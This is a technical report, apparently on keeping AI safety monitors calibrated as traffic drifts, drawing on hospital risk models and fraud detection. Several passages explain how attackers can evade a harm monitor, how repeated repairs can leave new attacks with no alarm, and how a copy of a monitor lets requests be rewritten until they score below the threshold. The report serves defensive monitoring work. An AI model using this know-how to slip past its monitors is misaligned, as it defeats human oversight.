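Betting-based tests limit the chance of a false alarm no matter how long monitoring continues. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before seeing each output, bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The odds are fair, so if the hypothesis is true, the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality guarantees that, under the same hypothesis, the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm set to sound when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being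 false, even if the operator checks the stake after every output.

In the worked example, the operator could bet that the flag rate has fallen from 1.079% to 1.019%, as it would if the detection rate dropped to 20%. Each flagged output multiplies the stake by 1.019/1.079, or 0.944, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 98.981/98.921, or 1.0006. If the flag rate is still 1.079%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it has fallen to 1.019%, the stake typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 175,000 outputs, on the second day.

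That is a best case because the operator correctly guessed the size of the change. An operator who can't do this has to spread the stake over several bets or learn from earlier outputs, so detection takes longer. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that a stake that falls to zero stays there, so no bet should risk the whole stake.

The guarantee can make detection slower. When Leong gave a KS alarm and a betting test the same reference scores, the KS alarm took 27.5 outputs on average and the betting test 35.7. The guarantee also assumes that the operator knows the old average score exactly. In Leong's simulations, estimating it from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from under 1% to as much as 4.5%.

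A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers only alarms that occur by chance when nothing has changed. Live traffic changes all the time, and a betting test can raise an alarm after correctly detecting a harmless change, such as a new customer or a public holiday.

### Using labels as they arrive

Reviewers finish audits one at a time, so the operator can start testing the labels before the week's queue is done. Hospitals monitor surgical outcomes this way. The simplest chart shows a running total of observed minus expected events. As *Nomogram Prediction of Anastomotic Leakage and Determination of an Effective Surgical Strategy* describes, the line rises by 1 − p if an event with predicted probability p happens and falls by p if it doesn't.

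Suppose every flagged output in the worked example has a calibrated score of 0.074. If the detection rate drops to 20%, only 2.0% of the flagged outputs are harmful, and the total falls by about 5.5 for every 100 audits. After 500 audits it would be about −27, more than four times the standard deviation expected by chance. The 45 reviewers could do 500 audits in under two hours. If they audit flags as they come in, this test would be much faster than the bet on the flag rate.

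A running total can wander a long way by chance, and a good period can hide the start of a bad one. A CUSUM chart avoids this by never going below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + W)

The weight W compares how likely the latest label is with and without the change that the operator wants to detect. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the weights for a change that multiplies the odds of an event by R:

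- harmful output: W = ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))
- harmless output: W = ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

The operator sets R to 0.5 to detect a halving of the odds. At a score of 0.074, each harmless output then adds 0.04 to the total and each harmful one subtracts 0.66. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used both kinds of chart to track newborn babies in poor condition, and their CUSUM looked for a halving or a 50% rise in the odds. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, reports that likelihood-based weights like these usually do better than simple differences between expected and observed events.

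The alarm sounds when the total passes a control limit. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes choosing the limit as balancing two average run lengths, the number of observations before a false alarm and the number before a real one. In the worked example, a chart with a limit of 5 would raise roughly one false alarm a week and detect the drop in detection rate after about 200 audits. With a limit of 8, it would raise roughly one false alarm every 20 weeks and detect the drop after about 320 audits. The extra delay is less than half an hour of the team's time, so the higher limit is clearly better here.

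Podkopaev and Ramdas use labels to test whether drift has increased the model's error. They calculate an upper bound on its average error in the old data and a lower bound on its average error in live data, which they update as labels arrive. The alarm sounds only if the live bound exceeds the old one by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. In a test on images of handwritten digits, people could see all the distortions, but only shifting the digits' position consistently triggered the alarm.

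The choice of error measure affects whether a test detects drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas use several measures, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). In the review queue, this score would fall from 0.069 to 0.022 when the detection rate dropped to 20%, because labels are easier to predict when almost all items are harmless. A test for a rising Brier score would not raise an alarm while missed harm quadrupled. It is safer to test whether observed harm is above or below expected harm.

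Farran's detector, PITMonitor, checks for any change in how outcomes relate to predictions. It records where each outcome falls within its predicted distribution, ranks that position among all earlier ones, and accumulates evidence that the ranks are uneven. Its false-alarm rate was 3.8% on the drift-free streams, and it detected a sudden change after 77 observations on average. ADWIN, an older detector, did better in this test, with 0.9% false alarms and a delay of 27 observations, but it lacks PITMonitor's guarantee on false alarms over an unlimited period. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and it can be slow to detect a change after a long stable period.

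When labels arrive late, each bet may depend only on labels that had arrived when the operator placed it. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* applies this rule to forecasts whose outcomes become known only after a lag.

### An alarm that starts a repair

Another option is to have a model predict the monitor's errors and to watch for a rise in the predictions, as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use such predictions to decide when to audit and repair a monitor. Their monitor is Llama Guard 3. Two probes read its internal state and estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong, one for outputs it calls safe and one for outputs it calls unsafe. If a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it. The maintenance loop has four steps:

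1. CUSUM charts count how often the probes suspect an error, and raise an alarm if the count rises.
2. The operator labels 300 fresh outputs and refits the probes.
3. The operator checks the result on 300 other labelled outputs. To pass, the detection rate and false-positive rate must each be no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift.
4. If the result fails, the operator adds up to three more batches of 300 labels, then retrains the monitor itself as a last resort.

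In the detection test, a category of harm absent from the probes' training data grew steadily from 0% to 30% of traffic over 19,000 outputs. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. By then, a typical run had produced about 7,300 outputs since the category first appeared, including about 420 from that category. The alarm also sounded in 14 of 90 runs without drift.

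A KS alarm on the monitor's ordinary scores did almost as well. It also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 drift-free runs. The probes therefore add little to detection. Their main advantage is that the operator can repair them with little effort.

Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in a successful repair within the label budget, and the median episode used 600 labels. Among these 79 passes, the detection rate rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 percentage points. Because each check used only 300 labels, the measured detection rate had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. One system that failed its check passed on a larger test set.

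Refitting a probe would take many more labeled outputs if harm were rare. In one of the checks, 47 of the 300 outputs were harmful, but in the worked example, 600 random outputs would contain fewer than one harmful output on average, too few to refit a probe. The drift was also simulated, a language model supplied the labels, and no attackers tried to fool the probes.

Repeated repairs also made some new attacks harder to notice, because the system treats the new mix of traffic as normal after each repair. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of different attacks, and two of them ended with a new attack that raised no alarm. In both, attack material already made up more than 40% of the reference traffic. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the operator would have had no labels to show whether the new material was doing damage.

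### Six hundred fewer flags

When attackers cut the detection rate from 80% to 20% in the worked example, the number of weekly flags falls from 10,790 to 10,190. The difference between two weeks' counts has a standard deviation of about 140 flags from chance alone. A fall of 600 is more than four standard deviations, and a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 comparisons.

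This assumes that the false-positive rate is otherwise constant. If it normally varies by 2% of its value, say from 1% to 1.02%, the standard deviation of the difference rises to more than 300 flags, and a fall of 600 is no longer unusual. Even a fall that is clearly real has several possible explanations.

| Explanation for 10,190 flags | True flags | False flags | Precision | Harmful outputs missed |
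|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate falls to 20% | 200 | 9,990 | 2.0% | 800 |
| Base rate falls to 0.024% | 192 | 9,998 | 1.9% | 48 |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.94% | 800 | 9,390 | 7.9% | 200 |
| Total traffic falls by 5.6% | 756 | 9,434 | 7.4% | 189 |

The operator can check the traffic explanation immediately by looking at the flag rate instead of the count. Auditing 300 flags would test the false-positive explanation, since reviewers would find about 24 harmful outputs if it were true and about 6 if harm had fallen or attackers had evaded the monitor. Auditing more flags wouldn't separate those last two cases because their queues are almost identical.

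The next table compares the alarms on larger changes of each kind. The KS and PSI figures assume bell curves.

| Alarm | Label shift: base rate falls to 0.024% | Benign drift: false-positive rate rises to 2% | Adversarial drift: detection rate falls to 20% | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS statistic, all scores | Below 0.001 | About 0.11 | Below 0.001 | Shows only the benign drift |
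| PSI, ten equal groups | Near zero | About 0.07 | Near zero | Nothing at the usual cut-offs |
| Kernel test on embeddings | Probably no alarm | Alarm if content has changed enough | Probably no alarm | Changed content, but not whether it is harmful |
| Flag rate | Down 6% | Up 93% | Down 6% | Benign drift from the other two, if false flags rise |
| Harmful share of audited flags (7.4% expected) | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.0% | Little, unless combined with the flag rate |
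| Probes that predict errors | No alarm | Alarm for "unsafe" verdicts, if the probes recognise the errors | Alarm for "safe" verdicts, if the probes recognise enough errors | Benign from adversarial drift, if the probes still work |
| Harmful share of unflagged outputs (0.020% expected) | 0.005% | 0.020% | 0.081% | Adversarial drift from label shift |

The random audits in the last row are slow. Reviewing a sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs would take the 45 reviewers almost as long as the week's entire queue. The sample would contain about eight harmful outputs after the evasion, and usually one or none after the fall in harm.

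## How do hospitals recalibrate risk predictions?

Hospitals can often repair a drifting risk model by adjusting one or two numbers. Over the years, models that predict outcomes such as death after surgery tend to keep ranking patients well, but the probabilities they give become too high. In several comparisons, small adjustments worked about as well as refitting the whole model, or better, and needed data from fewer patients. An AI company can use the same methods once audit labels show that a monitor's scores are miscalibrated. But some of what hospitals have learned fails when people try to get lower scores, which patients don't do.

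### From a new intercept to a full refit

Statisticians rank repairs by how much of the old model they keep. In the table, L is the log-odds of the original score, and x₁ to x_q are the model's q predictors, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. For a probe, the predictors would be its input activations. Most of the formulas are two-outcome versions of those in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017).

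| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | a + L | 1 | None |
| Intercept and slope | a + bL | 2 | None if b is positive |
| Flexible curve | s(L) | Usually 3 or more | None if the curve always rises |
| Revised coefficients | a + bL + c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_q x_q, with a penalty that keeps each c near zero | q + 3 | Can change |
| Full refit | c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_q x_q | q + 1 | Can change |

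A new intercept multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, just as the base-rate correction does. The analyst estimates the factor from new labels, without needing to know the base rate first. Estimating a slope as well means fitting the calibration regression to the new patients, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used Platt scaling for hospital models of sepsis and delirium because it suits small datasets.

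A flexible curve can correct scores that are too high in one range and too low in another. Isotonic regression, a common choice, fits a series of steps that never go down, but it gives tied scores to all outputs on the same step. Revising the coefficients goes further by changing how much each predictor counts. A penalty on these changes keeps them small unless the new data strongly support them. A full refit discards the old coefficients.

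*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applied three of these updates to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The table shows some of the model's coefficients.

| | Original | New intercept | Intercept and slope | Revised coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
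| Open chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The new intercept roughly halves every patient's odds. The slope multiplies every coefficient by about 1.34, which spreads the predictions out. Revision changes the model much more. Open chest surgery raised the odds of complications by 64% in the original model and lowers them by 60% in the revised one. AUROC barely improves, so the reversal may reflect chance or local practice more than a real change in what makes the operation dangerous.

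These updates need more labels if a monitor sorts outputs into several kinds of harm. With k categories, updating only the intercepts means estimating k − 1 numbers, and updating both intercepts and slopes means estimating k(k − 1). A monitor with five kinds of harm and one harmless category would need 5 numbers for the intercepts alone and 30 for intercepts and slopes together. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues also found that recalibration can change the ranking when there are more than two categories.

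### Closed testing

An analyst can let the data decide how far to go. Vergouwe and colleagues devised a closed testing procedure for this purpose, and *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* used it on two models of death after heart-valve replacement. The procedure compares a full refit with simpler options, starting with the simplest:

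1. Compare the refit with the original model. If the refit doesn't fit the new data significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with a new intercept. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with a new intercept and slope. If the refit isn't significantly better, use the intercept and slope. If it is, use the refit.

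Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, whose statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how probable each model makes the observed outcomes. For a two-outcome model with q predictors, the three tests have q + 1, q and q − 1 degrees of freedom. With eight predictors and a 5% significance level, the cut-offs are 16.9, 15.5 and 14.1. If the statistic is 24 for the refit against the original and 12 for the refit against the new intercept, the procedure chooses the new intercept, because 24 is above the first cut-off and 12 is below the second. When the original model is still correct, the chance of changing it is 5%, because any change requires the first test to wrongly reject it.

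However, the procedure can miss a simple problem. Suppose a new intercept alone would improve the statistic by 6, which is above the cut-off of 3.8 for a single number. The eight other numbers in the refit would add about 8 by chance, for a total of 14. That is below the cut-off of 16.9 for all nine numbers, so the hospital would probably keep a model whose predictions are clearly too high.

The procedure can also favour a refit even when recalibration alone would help a lot. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues tested a model for women whose pregnancy doesn't show on an ultrasound scan. Recalibration greatly improved the predictions, but closed testing still selected revised coefficients. This seems reasonable because the original coefficients came from much less data than the new ones would. The original model was based on 197 women, only 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy, while the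 updates used 1,422 women from the same hospital and 873 from another.

Closed testing in this form would not work for a probe with 350,000 parameters, like the one on Beam, because a refitted probe could match almost any set of audit labels perfectly. An operator could still use similar tests to choose between keeping the original scores, updating the intercept, updating both the intercept and slope, and fitting a flexible curve.

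### Years of drift

EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, became less well calibrated over time without a steady decline in how well it ranked patients by risk. Its developers built it in 1999 with data from 14,781 patients in eight European countries. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died in hospital, and EuroSCORE predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died, and it predicted 7.6%. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

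The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on risky cases as care improved. Better care meanwhile reduced deaths, and the death rate fell by a third. An analyst who watched only the unlabelled scores would have concluded that surgery was becoming more dangerous.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012, using data from 43 countries. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compared the two on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital, 2.4% of whom died. One version of the old model gave a median prediction of 10.7%, while the new model gave 1.6%, which was much closer but too low. *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality* reports that, within a decade, several papers had suggested that EuroSCORE II was overestimating risk too.

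The type of model can affect how fast its calibration drifts. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) followed seven models for nine years after building them from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but they overpredicted that risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. A related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), found that one regression model of mortality, which used a penalty to limit its coefficients, drifted about as little as a random forest, so model complexity isn't the only protection against drift.

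Davis and colleagues recommend updating models in response to rapid drift instead of only once or twice a year. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system for this that compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive and alerts the hospital's IT team when performance declines.

An alert should lead to a search for the cause before anyone refits the scores. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI in use, found that calibration failed before ranking did. The decline followed missing inputs, late data and changes in the available features more closely than changes in the patients. A new intercept might correct the average prediction while hiding a broken data feed. For a safety monitor, the equivalent fault could be a logging change that cuts off the end of long conversations.

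Adjusting only the intercept doesn't recalibrate every model that still ranks patients well. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid cancer model with an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on new patients but a calibration slope of 0.304, which means the differences between patients' predicted log-odds were more than three times too large. A new intercept would correct the average prediction but leave the highest predictions too high and the lowest too low.

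### Small updates against refits

The most direct comparison of updating methods uses data from lung transplants. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used data from 2,853 US patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009 to build a model that predicts death within a year. They then updated the model every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table compares updating on only the latest quarter with updating on the latest eight.

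| Strategy | AUROC, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | AUROC, eight quarters | Slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| New intercept | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.608 | 0.803 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.607 | 0.917 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| Full refit | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.602 | 0.761 |

Refitting on one quarter of data worked very badly. It estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, and the slope of 0.021 means that the predicted differences between patients were almost unrelated to who died. Its Brier score was 0.118, no better than never updating, while both kinds of recalibration scored 0.113. With eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration's Brier score but never beat it. Closed testing changed the model in only 12 of the 24 quarters, but five of those changes were refits.

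Recalibration performed best even though the original model ranked patients poorly and its coefficients may therefore have contained little worth preserving. But the test gave all the updates an unrealistic advantage. A real hospital could not have used one quarter's outcomes in time for the next, because it takes a year to learn whether a patient survives for a year.

A longer fitting window provides more data but makes the model more out of date. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years is calibrated to the middle of that period. It would be about two and a half years out of date when first used.

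Shorter windows are practical when events are common. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) tested a model of 28-day survival on COVID-19 patients in a New York hospital group. The death rate fell from 23% in the earlier data to 11% among the 25,677 later patients. The model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.758, but its average calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.119. The researchers then measured calibration error over a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the model whenever the error exceeded 0.03.

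A new intercept reduced the error on the later patients to 0.021, a new intercept and slope reduced it to 0.016, and re-estimating the coefficients reduced it to 0.014. Levy and colleagues chose the new intercept and slope because re-estimation improved on it only slightly and needs more patients. For a more complex model, made of many decision trees, a new intercept alone did as well as any other method.

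Their trigger would not suit a monitor. A window of 2,000 patients contained about 220 deaths, but 2,000 random outputs in the worked example would contain about two harmful ones. The trigger also uses a calibration error averaged over all cases. Like ECE, that average would stay too low to set off the trigger even if every score were ten times too high.

### When a new intercept makes things worse

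In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated several kinds of change, with 600 datasets for each. When only the overall death rate rose or fell, fitting a new intercept every quarter worked about as well as any other method. When nothing changed, updating made calibration slightly worse because each update added random error.

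A new treatment was harder to handle. In one set of simulations, hospitals offered it to the oldest patients first and then to younger ones. Without updates, the calibration intercept was between −0.58 and −1.18 in the last three quarters. Quarterly intercept updates brought it to about −0.3, but predictions were still too high on average because the treatment kept spreading after each update. The updates also couldn't account for which patients had received the treatment. Refitting the model with treatment as a predictor brought the intercept to within 0.02 of zero.

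But refitting needs enough events in every important group. When a small group of patients with another illness also got the treatment, the software could refit the model in only 5% to 32% of the smaller datasets, depending on the quarter. Bayesian updating starts from the old coefficients and moves them only as far as the new data justify. It performed best in most of Tanner and colleagues' simulations, but each update on a million records took 12 to 24 hours.

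No method was consistently best on those records, which came from British general practices and were used to predict death from COVID-19. One method fitted a new intercept to data from August–October 2020, when the virus was killing few people. Its predictions for the following winter were far too low, with a calibration intercept of 3.16, which corresponds to about 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The model from the first wave, with no update, was too low by a factor of less than two. Refitting and Bayesian updating were almost exactly right, probably because they had added current regional case rates as a predictor. In the next period, the first-wave model, still not updated, was the best calibrated.

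An operator whose harmful traffic comes in campaigns could make the same mistake. Recalibrating after a quiet month would lower all the scores just before the next campaign. Giving the monitor a frequently updated signal of current risk, such as recent confirmed abuse from similar accounts, would help, as would keeping the old intercept until several months of labels consistently support a new one.

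### Two centres with different rates of disease

Kawasaki disease inflames children's blood vessels and can cause aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted medium to giant aneurysms, which affected 2.4% of 2,334 children at a centre in Suzhou and 9.7% of 443 at a centre in Fuzhou. This seems at first to be a simple case of label shift, and they corrected the predictions with a new intercept for each centre.

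| | Suzhou, before | Suzhou, after | Fuzhou, before | Fuzhou, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 0.054 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.201 | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.089 |

The miscalibration in Fuzhou came mainly from the training data, in which oversampling had raised the share of children with aneurysms from 2.4% to 49%. The paper attributes it to Fuzhou's higher rate of aneurysms, but a model calibrated for 2.4% would predict too few aneurysms where the rate is 9.7%, and this one predicted almost five times too many. The raw predictions averaged more than 40% in both cities, so the O:E ratios differ by a factor of about four, as the disease rates do. If Fuzhou had used the model with Suzhou's new intercept, the predicted total of aneurysms would have been about three-quarters too low.

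The new intercept was fitted and tested on the same 443 children in Fuzhou, so the O:E ratio of exactly 1 isn't evidence that the repair will last. The model still overestimated risk for children with predictions above 20%. Its Brier score after the repair was 0.089, slightly worse than the 0.088 from predicting 9.7% for every child. A new slope might have helped, but with only 43 aneurysms, the slope's 95% confidence interval before the repair ran from 0.35 to 1.09, so it was unclear whether the slope needed changing.

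If a monitor was trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless examples, its first new intercept would likewise mainly correct for that mix. After that, each new product or customer group may need its own intercept.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Hospitals have also dealt with overloaded queues. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It compared two weeks at each hospital, one three weeks before the week of the first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

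Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to just 14%, and the number of alerts would not have risen at all. The rest must have come from COVID-19 patients or others with higher scores. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from these figures how many of the extra alerts were false.

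The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about too many of them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond to alerts. Raising the threshold would have been less drastic. The hospitals would have had to drop the lowest-scoring 30% of alerts to get back to 953 a day.

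### When treatment changes the labels

A useful prediction can look wrong because doctors acted on it. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of dying, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Twenty patients die instead of 40, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) is 0.5. An analyst who mistakes this for overprediction will recalibrate the score to 20%. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the next 100 patients like these will go untreated, and 40 of them will die.

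Treatment that depends on the score lowers the risk only as long as the score stays high enough to trigger it, whereas the improvement in heart surgery benefits future patients whatever their score. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues note that hospitals never observe what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

One model can also affect another. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports on a simulation with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which models predicting death and kidney injury could impair their own performance and each other's. For example, if a kidney warning leads to treatment that also prevents some deaths, the data for the mortality model change too.

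Jenkins and colleagues propose continuous surveillance with prequential testing, which checks each prediction against its outcome before using that outcome in an update. This would reveal a change in calibration early, but researchers had not yet applied it to clinical models, and the outcomes would still include the effects of treatment. A more direct remedy is to record who received treatment and estimate the risk without it, which requires some untreated patients at every level of risk. If every high-scoring patient gets treatment, hospitals have no similar untreated patients to compare them with, and randomly withholding an effective treatment would be hard to justify.

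Audit labels avoid much of this problem. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whether or not the company later bans the user who asked for them, so the ban doesn't change the output's label. The labels are still contaminated if the monitor stops the output before the AI system finishes it, because reviewers then have to judge the request alone. They are also contaminated if the company defines harm by what happened afterwards, such as whether an attack succeeded.

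### Scores that people try to lower

The small updates that hospitals prefer should also work for monitors when only the base rate or the harmless traffic has changed, but they fail when people learn to evade the monitor. The table shows the results of applying a new intercept to the three kinds of drift from the worked example, each of which reduces the harmful share of the queue to 3.8%. These results assume a monitor with only two scores, one for flagged outputs and one for unflagged ones, and an operator with plenty of labels from random traffic.

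| Drift | Flagged: score after new intercept (true share 3.8%) | Unflagged: score after new intercept | Unflagged: true share | Slope, if fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 3.8% | 0.010% | 0.010% | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate rises from 1% to 2% | 4.3% | 0.011% | 0.020% | 0.88 |
| Detection rate falls from 80% to 40% | 7.6% | 0.021% | 0.061% | 0.70 |

The new intercept corrects scores exactly when the base rate changes, and almost exactly within the queue when the amount of harmless traffic changes. It does almost nothing to correct for evasion, because the total amount of harm hasn't changed. Scores for flagged outputs are still twice what they should be, and scores for unflagged outputs are still a third of what they should be. Fitting a slope as well would correct both groups in all three cases.

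Recalibration doesn't change how the monitor ranks outputs, so the operator would have to retrain it on examples of the new evasion to catch the 600 harmful outputs that now go unflagged. Retraining is the kind of large update that did worst with small samples in the transplant study. The examples are also harder to get than a hospital's labels, because a hospital normally learns which patients died regardless of their scores.

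Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues recommend that developers make clinical models available so that other researchers can test them. Sharing a safety monitor is riskier because an attacker with a copy can rewrite a request until its score falls below the threshold, whereas a patient who reads a clinical model's coefficients can't change their age.

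## How do fraud teams cope with late and selective labels?

Fraud teams, unlike hospitals, deal with people who are trying to get low scores. Investigators can check only a small number of suspicious payments a day, and the team learns of most other frauds when customers complain, often weeks later. Teams cope by training separate models on investigators' verdicts and on late labels, correcting scores for the way they chose the training data, and adjusting each new model to raise about as many alerts as the old one. An AI company can copy most of these methods, but it has no customers who complain about the harm its monitor missed.

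### From payment to label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that a payments company uses every day. A payment goes through up to five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance.
2. Blocking rules stop payments that look clearly fraudulent.
3. Scoring rules, which investigators write by hand, give high scores to known patterns, such as two purchases on different continents within an hour.
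4. A statistical model estimates the probability that each authorised payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators call the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent.

In the experiments, investigators can check 100 cards a day, so the workload is fixed and the effective threshold moves with the traffic. When they confirm a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments, so one alert can produce several labels.

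Verification latency is the delay between a payment and its label. Alerts get their labels quickly, but for other frauds the delay depends on how soon cardholders read their statements and how long the paperwork takes. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the team labels it genuine. Some of these payments are frauds that the cardholder overlooked, and their labels are never corrected.

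### Why the latest payments look too safe

Suppose that 400 of a day's 200,000 payments are fraudulent and that the model's scores are calibrated. The 100 alerts each score 40%, and investigators confirm 40 of them. Over the next week, cardholders report 90 of the other 360 frauds. An analyst who treats all remaining payments as genuine would count 130 frauds, compared with the 400 the model predicted, for an O:E ratio of 0.33.

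Fitting a new intercept to these labels would multiply the odds for every payment by about 0.31. The alerts' scores would fall from 40% to 17%, even though investigators had confirmed that 40% was right. All other scores would fall to less than a third of their correct values. Fitting a slope as well would not fix this, because the missing labels are concentrated among low scores and would make the original scores look too cautious.

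A few weeks later, most of the missing reports have arrived and the day's O:E ratio is close to 1, but by then the latest week of payments looks too safe. A chart of known fraud by date therefore tends to dip at the end, and a team could easily mistake that dip for success.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate only on payments old enough for nearly all disputes to have arrived, but the scores then reflect traffic from a month or more ago. Another is to scale up the early reports. If cardholders usually report a quarter of frauds within a week, 90 reports in the first week imply about 360 frauds. This works as long as people keep reporting at the same speed. A new scam that takes longer to notice would look like a fall in fraud.

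### Separate models for early and late labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on investigators' feedback and another on older payments whose labels have all arrived. The system averages the two classifiers' probabilities and alerts investigators to the 100 riskiest cards. It retrains both classifiers every day.

They tested this on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the main experiment, all labels arrived after seven days. The feedback classifier used the last 15 days of investigators' verdicts, and the other classifier used eight days of older payments. The main measure was card precision, the share of the 100 checked cards that had been used for fraud. The table gives results for the larger dataset, from 2014–2015.

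| Training data | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and late labels, in separate classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for all payments in the last week (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and late labels, pooled in one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |

Pooling the feedback with the late labels gave no better card precision than using the late labels alone, probably because the feedback had little influence among more than a million older payments. Keeping the two sets of labels separate found almost 50% more fraudulent cards.

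The feedback helps partly because it is recent. A classifier with correct labels for the whole of the last week found five more fraudulent cards per 100 than one with only late labels. But the feedback classifier did slightly better still, with far fewer labels. Its training data came from high-risk payments, the ones it has to put in order at the top of the queue. It also had the worst AUROC in the table, so an operator who chose a monitor by AUROC would have rejected it.

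Retraining on late labels alone may achieve little. In a second experiment with a delay of 15 days, a classifier that was never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checked, one retrained on late labels found 24, and the combined system found 38. On the smaller dataset, from 2013, the figures were 20, 24 and 38.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct the feedback classifier for selective labels by giving less weight to payments that were more likely to be selected. Card precision fell from 32% to 26%, because the weights reduced the influence of the most likely frauds.

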